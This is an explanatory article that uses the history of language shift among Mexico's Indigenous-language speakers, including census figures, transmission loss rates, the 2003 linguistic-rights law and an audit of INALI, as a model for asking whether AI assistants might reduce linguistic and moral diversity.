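# Language loss as a model for AI's long-run effect on cultural and moral diversity

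## What are language shift and AI-mediated communication, and why compare them?

Language shift happens when a community switches from its own language to another, usually over several generations. If the shift continues until the language has no native speakers left, the result is called language loss. Shift is under way on every inhabited continent. In Mexico, for instance, the share of people who speak an Indigenous language has fallen for a century.

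AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are a much newer influence on how people use language. They write, translate and answer questions in conversation, and companies have trained them mostly on text in a few dominant languages. People who rely on them might come to speak, write and perhaps judge more alike. Nobody can check this across generations yet, because the children now growing up with assistants have no children of their own. The main reason to compare AI assistants with language shift is that language shift has run its full course many times, and linguists have studied it closely.

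### How a family changes its language

In this invented example, Juana grows up in a village in southern Mexico where everyone speaks Mixtec. She learns enough Spanish to sell at the market in town and uses Mixtec for everything else. Her son Mateo goes to a school that teaches only in Spanish, then finds building work in the city. He speaks Mixtec with his mother and Spanish with nearly everyone else, including his wife. The couple speak Spanish to their daughter Lucía because they want school to be easier for her than it was for him. Lucía understands her grandmother's jokes in Mixtec but answers in Spanish, and her own children will not hear Mixtec at home.

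Mateo never forgot his Mixtec, but its transmission failed. Transmission is the passing of a language (or a norm) from one generation to the next, above all from parents to children. It failed after Mixtec had gradually been used in fewer of what linguists call domains, the settings in which people use a language, such as home, school, market or court. Juana used Spanish only at the market, but a generation later Mateo used Mixtec almost only with Juana. Spanish was the dominant language, the one that gives most access to schooling, work, government and media in that place, and so it had the higher status. Status means the social and economic advantage that speakers expect from a language, and mathematical models of language competition express it as a number between 0 and 1.

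Mateo could have spoken Mixtec to Lucía at home and left Spanish to the school, and she would have grown up with both, so learning Spanish did not by itself make the family lose Mixtec. When a whole community does this generation after generation, linguists call it stable bilingualism, and it is common. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) compared 6,511 spoken languages and found that those in contact with more neighbouring languages were, on average, less endangered. Languages tended to be more endangered where roads were denser and people had more years of schooling. The paper suggests that roads tie remote places to towns, commerce and central government, while schools often leave no room for the home language. These are correlations, and the schooling figures are national averages, so they cannot show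 what happened in any one village. The best model accounted for 34% of the variation in endangerment.

The family's story is also a mild case of language loss. The speakers of some languages were massacred, and some governments punished children for speaking their own language or took them from their parents. Bromham and colleagues point out that present-day statistics on roads and schools cannot fully capture that history.

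### How many languages are endangered

World totals usually come from Ethnologue, SIL Global's catalogue of languages. Its 2026 edition, which Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) presents, covers more than 7,000 living languages. Ethnologue counts a language as living even if nobody speaks it as a first language any more, provided a community still identifies with it. A language can therefore be lost in the sense defined above and still appear in the total. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* reports that speakers are very unevenly spread, with just 23 languages accounting for more than half the world's people.

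Estimates of the share of languages that are endangered range from about two fifths to a half. Bromham and colleagues put it at 37% of the languages they studied, and Ethnologue puts it at roughly 40%. In July 2026, Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* reported that half of some 7,500 spoken and signed languages are endangered and that about four disappear each year. Part of the difference comes from which languages each source counts and how it defines "endangered".

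Most linguists who need such a line use the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale, or EGIDS. Paul Lewis and Gary Simons published it in 2010, extending Joshua Fishman's eight-level scale to thirteen levels. A higher number means the language is in a weaker position. According to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, none of the earlier schemes was adequate for a worldwide assessment. Ethnologue now gives an EGIDS estimate for every language in each country where people speak it.

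| Level | Label | Who uses the language, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | International, National, Provincial, Wider Communication | People use it for work and in mass media well beyond one community; at levels 0–2 it usually has a role in government too |
| 4 | Educational | In vigorous use, with a standard form, a literature and schools that support them |
| 5 | Developing | In vigorous use; some people read and write a standard form |
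| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it face to face, and the situation is sustainable |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but it is losing users |
| 7 | Shifting | Adults of child-bearing age can speak it among themselves but do not pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents and older people still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly Extinct | Only grandparents and older people speak it, and they rarely have the chance |
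| 9 | Dormant | Nobody has more than symbolic command of it, but a community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody uses it or identifies with it |

Bromham and colleagues count a language as endangered from level 6b upwards. If every family in Juana's village did what hers did, the village's Mixtec would be at level 6a when Mateo was a boy, 7 when Lucía was small, and 8a once Mateo was a grandfather. The whole decline would happen within Mateo's lifetime, and for much of that time a visitor would hear fluent Mixtec everywhere.

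This is why the lower half of the scale is based on whether children learn the language rather than on how many people speak it. A language with tens of thousands of speakers is in danger if parents have stopped using it with their children, while one with 500 speakers may be secure if every child in the community learns it first. Still, the number of first-language speakers was the strongest single predictor of endangerment in the study by Bromham and colleagues. They estimate that, without intervention, the rate of language loss could triple within 40 years and more than 1,500 languages could be lost by the end of the century.

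The process is much older than modern schools and roads. In July 2026 a team led by Damian Blasi published a reconstruction of the number of languages over the past 12,000 years. The team estimated the size of early language groups from 171 hunter-gatherer and fisher societies, then simulated thousands of paths from that starting point to the present. In most simulations, the number of languages peaked in the tens of thousands between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell fast as large states and empires expanded, according to the Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026). These are model results, since nobody has counted prehistoric languages, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. The work also relies on the time new languages take to form, which Science News reports is some 500 to 1,000 years after a population splits in two. At that pace,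 new languages cannot make up for losses that happen within a lifetime.

### What AI-mediated communication is

In AI-mediated communication, an AI system drafts, rewrites, translates, suggests or answers on a person's behalf. *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 research agenda by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defined the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages for one of them to reach some goal. The paper predates ChatGPT, and its examples were modest, such as autocorrect and Gmail's suggested replies.

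Such systems differ in several ways that matter for diversity. One is magnitude, or how much the system changes a message. Fixing a spelling mistake leaves the sender's words alone, while generating the whole message replaces them. Another is autonomy. A sender who picks among three suggested replies has more control than one whose software answers unsupervised. Hancock and colleagues also distinguish systems by their goal (such as making the sender look trustworthy or funny), their medium, and whether they serve the sender or the receiver.

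They left out conversations in which a person talks only to the machine, as with Apple's Siri. That exclusion matters more today than it did in 2020. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, practical advice has overtaken help with writing as the most common type of request, at 28.1%. Someone who asks for advice is often not writing to anybody. The exchange may still affect which language the person uses and what they think is right, so a comparison with language shift has to include these conversations as well as messages between people.

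By early December 2026, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Its users are also less concentrated in a few countries than they were, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes growth across regions and languages.

### Three routes to less diversity

People may change the language they use. Suppose Lucía has a cousin, Tomás, who does speak Mixtec. He asks an assistant in Mixtec about a sick goat, gets a garbled answer, and asks again in Spanish. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026), which uses the Hakka language in Taiwan as its example, calls this functional exclusion and distinguishes it from ordinary switching. Bilingual people switch languages all day for their own reasons, and the worry is only about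 the extra switching that happens because the tool works badly in the language they would have preferred.

People may also keep their language but come to express themselves more alike in it. This is one form of homogenisation, a reduction in the differences between how people or groups write, speak or judge. Gmail's suggested replies are an early example of how this might happen. A early study of similar suggestions in text messaging found them too cheerful. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's wording, so Hancock and colleagues thought the cheerfulness could spread to people who never use the feature. They did not assume that such tools would always make people more alike, since a tool that draws its suggestions from one organisation's or party's vocabulary could push groups further apart.

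AI assistants might also reduce normative diversity, the variety of moral and social rules that different groups hold and live by. Tomás, for example, asks an assistant whether he owes his parents part of his wages. Many other people ask the same few assistants similar questions, and if the answers lean one way, opinion might drift that way too. Normative diversity could shrink while people still speak fluent Mixtec, or persist after they have all switched to Spanish.

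Each of these routes needs its own evidence. A record of Mixtec speakers turning to Spanish would not show whether their Spanish resembles anyone else's, and AI-assisted essays that read alike would not show that their writers agree about anything. Chang thinks the existing experiments support plausible mechanisms but do not directly prove that minority languages will decline.

The routes can even work against each other. An assistant that worked well in Mixtec would give Tomás less reason to switch, but if its makers had trained it only on one town's Mixtec, it would also nudge speakers from elsewhere towards that town's usage. Chang sees the same risk in better tools for any minority language, and so argues that access and the survival of variation need to be measured separately.

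### What it takes for one process to model another

Language shift can serve as a model for the effect of AI only if the causes match as well as the outcomes, because two things can decline over the same period for unrelated reasons. Handwritten letters have become rare over the same decades as many small languages, but no linguist would use the decline in letters to forecast the future of a language such as Mixtec.

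In the invented family, Spanish offered Mateo more than Mixtec did, so he used it in more and more domains and then did not pass Mixtec on. With fewer young speakers, Mixtec became less useful to those who still had it, which gave the next parents another reason to choose Spanish. For AI to have a similar effect, an assistant would first have to be clearly more useful to people who adopt a dominant language, style or set of norms. People would then have to change their habits in response, the new habits would have to reach their children, and the change would have to reinforce itself. Chang suggests that this reinforcement might happen for languages because people who switch write less in the small language, so later models have less human text to learn from and the tools stay poor. He adds that fresh data collection, human correction or institutional support could interrupt this cycle. These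 conditions might all hold for the choice of language, but an assistant might not be clearly more useful to people who adopt dominant norms.

Biology offers a useful precedent, because researchers already study language loss with tools made for species loss. Bromham and colleagues compare their figures for endangered languages with the shares of amphibians, mammals and birds threatened with extinction (around 40%, 25% and 14%). They also use statistical methods from biology to account for the fact that related or neighbouring languages, like related or neighbouring species, are not independent cases. But they do not assume that languages and species are lost for the same reasons, and they say that the threats often differ. A language can disappear while its speakers' grandchildren are thriving, whereas a species disappears when its members die without offspring.

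The same study found no support for the common and plausible assumption that contact between languages drives loss. If it did, languages on islands or in rough terrain should be safer than others, and languages with many neighbours should be at greater risk. Instead, languages on islands or in rough terrain were no safer, and those with many neighbours were at lower risk. An analogy between language loss and AI should be tested in the same way, against predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

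Chang offers several testable propositions but has not tested them. One is that the worse an assistant performs in a minority language, the more often people who can and want to use that language will switch away from it, even after allowing for their proficiency, the task and their earlier preferences. If careful studies found no such extra switching, an early step in the comparison would lose its support. Another is that AI systems which favour dominant norms will remove dialect words and cultural markers when they rewrite a text, even if they keep its meaning. The matching prediction for moral and social norms would be that people who often consult assistants move towards the assistants' usual answers, keep those views after they stop asking, and raise children who start with them. Researchers can begin testing most of this now, though the prediction about children will take decades to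 test.

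## How did Mexico's speakers of Indigenous languages move to Spanish?

Spanish has had higher status than any Indigenous language in Mexico since the 1520s, but most families who gave up their own language did so at least three centuries after the conquest. Status alone cannot explain the shift. It also depended heavily on how often people needed Spanish, and for a long time most villagers rarely needed it.

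### Colonial rule

When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztec Empire reached from the Gulf of Mexico to the Pacific, and its subjects spoke many languages. Diseases the Spaniards brought killed up to 90% of the population, according to *The Language Situation in Mexico* (Terborg, García Landa and Moore, 2006), which cites estimates of 25.3 million people in 1519 and 1 million in 1605. Other historians start from a much lower figure but also describe a catastrophe. More than a hundred languages disappeared in it, mostly because their speakers died rather than through language shift. Nothing in the comparison with AI assistants corresponds to this kind of loss.

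Among the survivors, colonial rule at first helped to spread Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, which already served for trade and government well beyond its home region. Friars found it easier to learn Nahuatl than to teach everyone Spanish, and they printed Nahuatl grammars, dictionaries and catechisms. In 1570 King Philip II made it the official language for dealing with the Indigenous people of the colony, New Spain. Town councils wrote their minutes, wills and land sales in Nahuatl. It was also used in the courts, and to speakers of smaller languages it was itself a dominant language.

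The Crown's language policy was never consistent. Later kings told priests to teach Spanish, and in 1770 Charles III, at the urging of the archbishop of Mexico, ordered that Spanish replace the Indigenous languages altogether. But few villages had a school or a teacher who could carry out the order. Around 1810, officials still classed about six in ten of the colony's people as Indians, and most of them lived in communities that spoke an Indigenous language.

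### Independence and the Spanish-only school

After Mexico became independent in 1821, the new republic gave Indians the same rights as other citizens on paper and abolished the separate town governments through which they had run their own affairs. When these governments ended, written Nahuatl lost its official use. From 1856, liberal governments broke up the land that villages held in common, and many people who lost their fields went to work among Spanish speakers on estates or in towns.

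By 1900 only 15.4% of Mexicans spoke an Indigenous language. Violeta Vázquez-Rojas Maldonado, an undersecretary in Mexico's science ministry, gave that figure in a February 2025 speech, according to the news site veras.mx. It is not strictly comparable with the 1810 figure, because colonial officials classified people by descent and the early censuses probably missed many remote villages. But the gap is so wide that much of the shift probably took place in the nineteenth century, before most villages had a school.

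After the Revolution of 1910–1920, a new education ministry, founded in 1921, sent teachers into the countryside with a policy known as *castellanización*, roughly "making people speak Spanish". They taught only in Spanish, even to children who knew none, and many punished children for using their own language. In her speech *Día Internacional de la Lengua Materna*, Vázquez-Rojas Maldonado (2025) says that the attempt to unify the nation around one language brutally displaced many others. Supporters of *castellanización* saw it as a way out of poverty, since a villager who could read Spanish could read a contract or petition a court. From the late 1930s some educators taught children to read in their own language first, and from the 1960s the government hired bilingual teachers in large numbers. Even then, schools mostly used the Indigenous language to help children learn Spanish and dropped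 it in the higher grades.

It is hard to say how much of the twentieth-century decline the schools caused. Roads, factories and migration to the cities also spread in those decades, and national census figures cannot separate their effects from those of schooling. The nineteenth-century decline suggests that the shift to Spanish would have continued to some extent without castellanización, though perhaps more slowly and with less shame.

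Indigenous languages gained political attention late. On 1 January 1994 the Zapatista Army of National Liberation, whose members were mainly Tzotzil and Tzeltal speakers, seized several towns in the southern state of Chiapas. Terborg and colleagues note that Mexican newspapers had scarcely mentioned Indigenous languages before then. By the time a 2003 law recognised these languages as national languages, more than nine in ten Mexicans spoke none of them.

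### Nahuatl: five centuries beside Spanish

Nahuatl has survived centuries of contact with Spanish, so contact with a dominant language is not enough to destroy a smaller one. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) traces this contact through documents that Nahuatl speakers wrote for themselves. In the first generation they borrowed almost nothing, and used their own word for deer to mean horse. For about a century after that they borrowed Spanish nouns freely. From around 1650 they also borrowed verbs, small grammatical words and idioms, which suggests that many of them were bilingual by then, but they continued to raise their children in Nahuatl.

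Jane and Kenneth Hill's *Speaking Mexicano* (1986) describes a much later stage in towns on the slopes of the Malinche volcano, in the states of Puebla and Tlaxcala. People there call the language *mexicano*. Many of the men had taken jobs in city factories and needed Spanish every day. Their Mexicano was full of Spanish words, and they used more of them when they wanted to sound important. The Hills thought this mixture had helped the language survive, rather than being a sign of decay, because speakers could borrow the prestige of Spanish without giving up Mexicano.

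The Hills were more worried by purism. Some speakers, often older men who had done well in the Spanish-speaking world, insisted on a "legitimate" Mexicano free of Spanish, which hardly anyone could speak. Younger people heard that their own speech was spoiled, which gave them another reason to speak Spanish. The Malinche towns are only one part of the Nahuatl-speaking area, and the language is stronger in some others. Still, the Hills' work is good evidence that borrowing and shift are separate processes. A language can take in many foreign words while every child still learns it, or stay fairly free of them among grandparents whose grandchildren speak something else.

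Nahuatl speakers became able to use their language in fewer parts of their lives. Colonial villagers could farm, marry, pray and go to court among other Nahuatl speakers, but factory workers in Puebla and children in Spanish-only schools needed Spanish. Officials now estimate that half the children of Nahuatl-speaking mothers do not speak the language, so although Nahuatl has coexisted with Spanish for more than five hundred years, it could disappear from many places within a few generations.

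### Inside the household

Acanceh is a town of about 17,000 people near Mérida, the capital of Yucatán. Its older residents speak Maya with people their own age but not with their children or grandchildren, according to Mexico News Daily's *Intergenerational transmission of Maya language in Yucatán facing steep decline*. Less than a quarter of the town still uses the language. A child there may hear adults speak Maya to each other every day but almost never to her. Like Lucía in the invented family, she will probably have no Maya to pass on to her own children.

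Vázquez-Rojas Maldonado attributes the parents' choice to discrimination, asking who would want to pass on a language that could expose a child to it. She cites data from Conapred, the federal council against discrimination, in which 28% of Indigenous people reported having suffered discrimination and 31.4% of that group said it happened because they spoke their mother tongue. That is about 9% of Indigenous people. This figure may understate discrimination's role in the shift, because people who have stopped using their language in public are unlikely to report mistreatment for speaking it, and a parent may be acting on something that happened at school thirty years ago. The data show that the danger is real, but not how many parents act on it.

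Miguel Güemes Pineda, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Yucatán, attributes part of Maya's decline to young people who give up the language because of stigma (Quadratín Yucatán, 2023). A parent who speaks Maya to a teenage son may get only Spanish back, and may eventually switch to Spanish because it is easier.

Parents also expect Spanish to help their children. The 2025 edition of *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional de los Pueblos Indígenas*, from Mexico's national statistics institute (INEGI), compares people who both identify as Indigenous and speak an Indigenous language with everyone else. In 2023, those aged 15 and over had completed an average of 6.5 years of school, against 10.6 for the rest, and 19.1% of them could not read or write, against 2.8%. These gaps do not prove that speaking an Indigenous language holds people back. Speakers are older on average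 than other Mexicans, and many grew up where there was little schooling. Some people who went furthest in school may also have stopped speaking the language, which would exclude them from the speakers' figures. But parents could easily conclude that the language is a disadvantage, because they have to act on what they can see, and they see that the people with good jobs speak Spanish.

A child can learn both languages, but in practice people tend to use Spanish because everyone understands it. If a bilingual couple have one daughter-in-law who knows only Spanish, the whole family switches to Spanish when she joins them. Younger children also switch when an older sister comes home from school speaking Spanish. Schools could counter this by teaching Indigenous languages. Yucatán's constitution has required Maya lessons at elementary level since 2019, but Mexico News Daily reports that only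 651 of the state's 1,612 schools provide them.

Migration between states matters less than one might expect. The 2024 edition of INEGI's *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional de los Pueblos Indígenas* found that 86.0% of speakers lived in the state where they were born. But that figure is misleading because it leaves out moves from a village to a city in the same state, and it covers only people who still speak the language, which excludes migrants' Spanish-speaking children. People who never move also encounter Spanish, including online. Cuarto Poder's *Volver a conocernos* reports that the share of Mexican homes with internet access rose from 53.9% in 2020 to 75.7% in 2025.

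The rise in women working outside the home seems a weaker explanation. Aurelio Caamal, an expert quoted by Mexico News Daily, thinks it has made families less likely to pass on their language, and it could matter where only the mother speaks it. But in Acanceh, plenty of grandparents speak Maya, and they use Spanish with the children.

### How often transmission fails

Mexican officials sum up all these household decisions in one number, the loss rate. It is the percentage of children who do not speak an Indigenous language among those whose mothers do:

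loss rate = 1 − (children who speak the language ÷ all children of mothers who speak it)

The figures in Vázquez-Rojas Maldonado's speech come from a study, in press at the time, by Patricio Solís and Iván Alcántara of El Colegio de México, a research institute in Mexico City. The national rate is about 40%, compared with 50% for Nahuatl, 65% for Maya, and 100% for Kumiai and Paipai, two languages of Baja California. Mexico News Daily gives a rate of nearly 60% for Maya speakers in the state of Yucatán.

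Nahuatl and Maya, Mexico's two largest Indigenous languages, had roughly 1.7 million and 0.9 million speakers by INEGI's 2023 figures. Even so, if a loss rate of 50% applied equally to every family, only a quarter of speakers' grandchildren in the female line would speak the language. At 65%, about an eighth would.

The average hides differences between families. A rate of 50% could mean that half the children in every village have stopped learning Nahuatl, or that all the children in half the villages have stopped while those in the other half still learn it. The language would be in trouble everywhere in the first case, but in the second it could last for a long time in a smaller area. The real pattern lies somewhere between the two, and we can't tell where from a single national figure.

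The measure also misses children who learn from a father or grandmother when the mother speaks only Spanish, and it counts a child who understands everything but does not speak as a complete loss. For the smallest languages, it is based on very few mothers. The 100% rate for Kumiai means that no child in the data had learned the language from a Kumiai-speaking mother, though adults still speak it.

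Many languages are close to that point. In the 2020 census, 24 languages had fewer than 1,600 speakers and six had fewer than 100, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Mexico's Endangered Languages*. Kiliwa, also from Baja California, had three speakers in August 2026, according to López and Sánchez Dórame (2026) in *Pueblos originarios*.

Even the government does not yet fully know why parents stop passing on their languages. In the same speech, Vázquez-Rojas Maldonado invited researchers and groups of speakers to find out what causes the shift in each community.

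### Why the share falls while the number holds steady

Mexican censuses have asked about language since 1895, but the ages covered have changed. Until 2010 INEGI counted speakers from the age of five, and it has since included three- and four-year-olds, according to the Secretaría de Derechos Humanos de Guanajuato's *Indicadores de la población indígena en Guanajuato*. Some later figures still leave out the younger children. For example, up to 2015 the official series in the 2020 edition of INEGI's *Estadísticas a propósito del Día Internacional de los Pueblos Indígenas* covers people aged five and over. The 2020 figures below come from Indigenous Mexico's *Ethnic Identity in the 2020 Mexican Census*.

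| Year | Ages counted | Speakers | Share of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 and over | about 2.3 million | 16.0% |
| 2015 | 5 and over | about 7.2 million | 6.6% |
| 2020 | 3 and over | 7,364,645 | 6.1% |
| 2023 | 3 and over | 7.4 million | 5.9% |
| 2025 | whole population | more than 7.4 million | about 5.7% |

The speaker numbers for 1930 and 2015 are estimates calculated from the population and the share who spoke an Indigenous language, and the 2025 share was calculated in a similar way. The 2025 row comes from a survey for which interviewers visited 7.3 million homes in October and November of that year. INEGI designed the survey to be comparable with earlier counts, according to its *Encuesta Intercensal (EIC) 2025* (2026). The 2020 share would be 5.8% if measured against the whole population, so the share changed only slightly in five years.

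Over the whole period, Indigenous-language speakers' share of the population fell by well over half, while their number roughly tripled. The rest of the population grew much faster, partly because it kept gaining the children of Indigenous-language speakers.

In the 2023 survey, women aged 15 to 49 who spoke an Indigenous language had given birth to 2.16 children on average, and other women to 1.42, though many of them will have more. At the national loss rate of 40%, 100 speakers would have 216 children, of whom about 130 would learn the language and 86 would not. 100 other women would have 142 children, nearly all of whom would grow up without an Indigenous language. So although the speakers have more children, they raise fewer new speakers than the other women raise non-speakers, and the speakers' remaining 86 children add to the number of non-speakers.

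Speakers of Indigenous languages are older on average than other Mexicans. In 2023, 35.1% of speakers were 50 or over, against 27.0% of non-speakers, and only 15.1% were under 15, against 20.4%. INEGI's age breakdown also shows about a sixth fewer speakers aged 5 to 14 than in their forties. If every child of a speaker learned the language, speakers would be younger on average than other Mexicans, because they have larger families. The total number of speakers has held up because the large generations born in the middle of the twentieth century are still alive.

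A steady national total can also hide declines in particular places. In Yucatán, the share of people who speak Maya fell from 37.3% in 2000 to 23.7% in 2020, according to Güemes Pineda. The number of speakers fell much less, from 537,618 in 2010 to 519,167 in 2020. Migueles Gamboa (2026) reported in *Tres lenguas indígenas de Hidalgo registran disminución en su número de hablantes* that three of the five Indigenous languages in the state of Hidalgo are losing speakers.

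Many more people identify as Indigenous than speak an Indigenous language, though how many more depends on the survey. In 2023, 39.2 million people identified as Indigenous, and 7.0 million of them spoke an Indigenous language. The 2025 survey found only about 24 million, or 18.6% of the population, a figure that Hernández (2026) also reports in *México alcanza 130.9 millones de habitantes, revela encuesta del INEGI*. Births, deaths and migration cannot remove 15 million people in two years, so most of the drop must come from how the surveys asked the question or recorded the answers. Even on the lower figure, people who identify as Indigenous outnumber speakers by more than three to one.

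Larger families are unlikely to sustain the number of speakers for much longer. At current birth rates, Mexican women would have an average of 1.2 children, according to Hernández (2026), in *CDMX registra la tasa más baja de hijos por mujer en México*. Chiapas, where nearly a quarter of people speak an Indigenous language, has the highest rate of any state, at 1.8. Speakers there may have more children than their neighbours, but a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.8, the number of speakers would eventually fall even if every child learned the language.

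## What did legal recognition of Mexico's national languages change?

A 2003 law gave speakers of Indigenous languages in Mexico language rights that they can claim in courts, schools and government offices. Agencies have delivered only part of what the law requires, and nobody has shown that the law changed which language parents speak to their children.

### The 2003 law

In 2001 Congress amended Article 2 of the Constitution to recognise Mexico as a multicultural nation founded on its Indigenous peoples. The amendment also gave Indigenous people on trial the right to interpreters and defence lawyers who know their language. It led to the General Law on the Linguistic Rights of Indigenous Peoples, according to *Ley General de Derechos Lingüísticos de los Pueblos Indígenas*, an edition of the law from Puebla's state institute for Indigenous peoples (IPPI).

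Article 4 of Congreso de la Unión's *Ley General de Derechos Lingüísticos de los Pueblos Indígenas* (2003) makes Spanish and the Indigenous languages national languages with the same validity. The original version limited that validity to the territory and context in which people speak each language. Congress removed the limit in 2015, so on paper Mixtec now has the same standing in Mexico City as in Juana's village.

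Under Article 7, people can use an Indigenous language for any dealings with government. Juana, the grandmother in the invented family, could register a birth or ask for a land record in Mixtec. But the same article lets state governments decide, in consultation with Indigenous communities, which of their offices must be able to answer her in Mixtec. Only town governments in places with Indigenous-language communities have to make arrangements for this in all their offices.

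The law makes firmer promises about courts and schools. Federal authorities must give Indigenous people free interpreters and defenders who know their language and culture at every stage of a trial. The law also reverses *castellanización*, at least formally, by requiring education authorities to guarantee Indigenous children a bilingual education for all the compulsory years, with teachers who speak and write the local language.

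Enforcement is weak. The law sets no penalties of its own, though officials who break it are liable under the general rules for public servants. It created the National Institute of Indigenous Languages (INALI), which can advise governments, certify interpreters and help write grammars. But INALI cannot fine a court that holds a trial without an interpreter or order a school to replace a teacher who speaks the wrong language.

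People can still go to court themselves, and at least one important case succeeded. A 2014 broadcasting law required commercial stations to transmit in "the national language", meaning Spanish. Mardonio Carballo, a Nahua writer and broadcaster, challenged it, and in January 2016 the Supreme Court sided with him because Spanish is not the only national language. His case would have been much harder to make if the law had not recognized other national languages.

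### How many national languages are there?

The law left the job of listing the recognised languages to INALI. The catalogue was due by September 2004 under the law's timetable, but INALI did not publish it until January 2008.

The catalogue has three levels: 11 families, 68 linguistic groupings and 364 linguistic variants. A grouping covers all the forms of speech that share one people's name, such as Mixtec or Zapotec. Most people call the groupings languages, and with Spanish they make 69 national languages. That is the best short count, but it leaves out Mexican Sign Language, which a separate law on disability also recognises as a national language.

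Calling the groupings languages is a convention that INALI itself does not fully follow. INEGI's *Clasificación de lenguas indígenas 2018* (2020) explains that INALI considers a language to be something between a grouping and a variant. INALI has not yet drawn the boundaries at that middle level, and until it does, it wants people to treat the variants as languages. Counted that way, Mexico has 364 Indigenous languages.

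INEGI, the national statistics institute, draws its own boundaries at the middle level because it has to code what people tell census interviewers. It worked with the linguist Leonardo Manrique Castañeda on a list for the 1990 census. They separated forms of speech whose speakers could not understand each other, even if they shared a name, and combined those whose speakers could. The list now has 95 codes. It mostly matches INALI's groupings one to one, but four names account for much of the difference:

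| Name | Groupings in INALI's catalogue | Languages in INEGI's list | Variants in INALI's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatino | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Chinantec | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Mixtec | 1 | 5 | 81 |
| Zapotec | 1 | 9 | 62 |

INEGI does not apply its rule in every case. Its linguists considered Yaqui and Mayo to be one language, and Maya and Lacandón to be another, but the list still has a separate code for each of the four.

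The figure of 89 national languages that some writers give has no legal standing. It seems to come from reports on the 2010 census, as a count of the languages people said they spoke. The main code list in INEGI's *Clasificación de lenguas indígenas 2010* (2016) has 95 codes, but seven are catch-alls, such as plain "Zapoteco" for people who did not specify which Zapotec they spoke, which leaves 88 separately named languages. To reach 89, someone must have counted at least one catch-all answer, or a language from outside the main list, as a separate language.

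The two institutes have also disagreed about which languages still exist. INALI considers Cochimí extinct, but in recent years some people near Ensenada, in Baja California, have told interviewers that they speak it. The institutes agreed to count those in certain villages as speakers of Kumiai, a related language. INEGI considered Teko extinct, while INALI listed it as a living language of Chiapas. They agreed that people in the town of Mazapa who had reported speaking Kaqchikel would be counted as Teko speakers. Lacandón had only about 20 speakers in the 2010 census, and the institutes later agreed to add people in one part of Chiapas who had said they spoke Maya. A change in the reported number of speakers of a very small language may therefore come from the institutes reclassifying people's answers.

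These distinctions matter to anyone who relies on the law. If Juana were on trial, the court could give her a certified "Mixtec" interpreter who spoke a variant she could barely follow. The court would have met its duty to provide an interpreter for her language grouping, but she still would not understand the proceedings.

### What INALI could show for its work

In September 2025 the ASF, Mexico's federal audit office, finished an audit of INALI's work in 2024. Its report, *Educación y Cultura Indígena*, is the most detailed public check on how the law works in practice.

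INALI aimed to "attend to" 58 of the 68 languages by 2024 and reported that it had reached 49. When the auditors asked for evidence, INALI found that it had counted three languages twice and had no evidence for a fourth, Wixárika. It then added nine others, which brought the total to 54. One of the 54 is Afro-Seminole, which is not among the catalogue's 68 groupings.

INALI defines a language it attends to as one that has some written materials, community activities and help from institutions. But in its evidence for 2024, INALI placed each language under only one of these headings: 32 under institutional interventions, 13 under community activities and nine under language materials. In the body of their report, the auditors accept this evidence as proof that INALI worked with all 54 languages, but in their closing opinion they write that INALI did not provide the information needed to verify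 this.

Some of the interventions were slight. INALI listed 31 actions to revitalise languages in 2024, and the first nine were talks, panels and a poetry recital at a two-day event for International Mother Language Day. The event's attendance list includes speakers of 31 of the 32 languages in the institutional group. The auditors do not say that attendance was enough to qualify a language for the group, but the overlap suggests that the event was a large part of INALI's work on some of these languages that year.

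Other work was more substantial. In four very small language communities, INALI and its partners ran projects that involved children and teenagers in keeping their language in use. From 2020 to 2024, INALI also completed 26 publications and writing standards in 19 languages, mostly alphabets and spelling rules. These are useful because schools cannot easily print textbooks without an agreed spelling, but they do not give children more people to speak the language with.

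INALI told the auditors that it had no documentation of how its revitalisation work had affected the languages. It argued that its actions were never meant to revive a language on their own. It said revival means that families speak the language again and pass it on as a first language, which takes years of steady funding and depends mainly on the communities. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that a few workshops failed to save a language. But INALI could still have recorded whether the children in its projects spoke more of the language a year later. Without such records, it cannot tell which projects are worth repeating.

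The evidence on interpreters is better, because INALI could count the people it certified. Between 2020 and 2024 it certified or accredited 631 "bilingual agents", about 50% more than its target of 420. Of these, 285 are interpreters, and the rest are translators, assessors of other speakers, or people with a more general accreditation. Together they cover only 28 of the 68 groupings. Nahuatl has 180 agents and Otomí 96, while Tlapanec and Tarahumara have only one assessor each. People certified before 2020 may fill some gaps, but a right to an interpreter is little use to a defendant if nobody qualified speaks the language. Even Mixtec, with 37 agents, has more than twice as many variants as agents.

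There is demand for INALI's advice, mostly about access to justice, which was the subject of 109 of the 152 requests it received in 2024. INALI had less success getting other public institutions to adopt practices that support language rights. It planned for 363 to do so and reported that 119 had, but it could produce completed questionnaires from only 39. Of those 39 institutions, 14 said they did not use bilingual staff. INALI replied that the real target was 75 institutions, but it had no documents to support that figure.

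INALI did all this with very little money. The government approved 68.4 million pesos for INALI's main programme in 2024, and INALI spent 59.5 million after cuts under federal austerity rules. That is about eight pesos for each speaker of an Indigenous language. Adjusted for inflation, INALI spent slightly less than in 2020.

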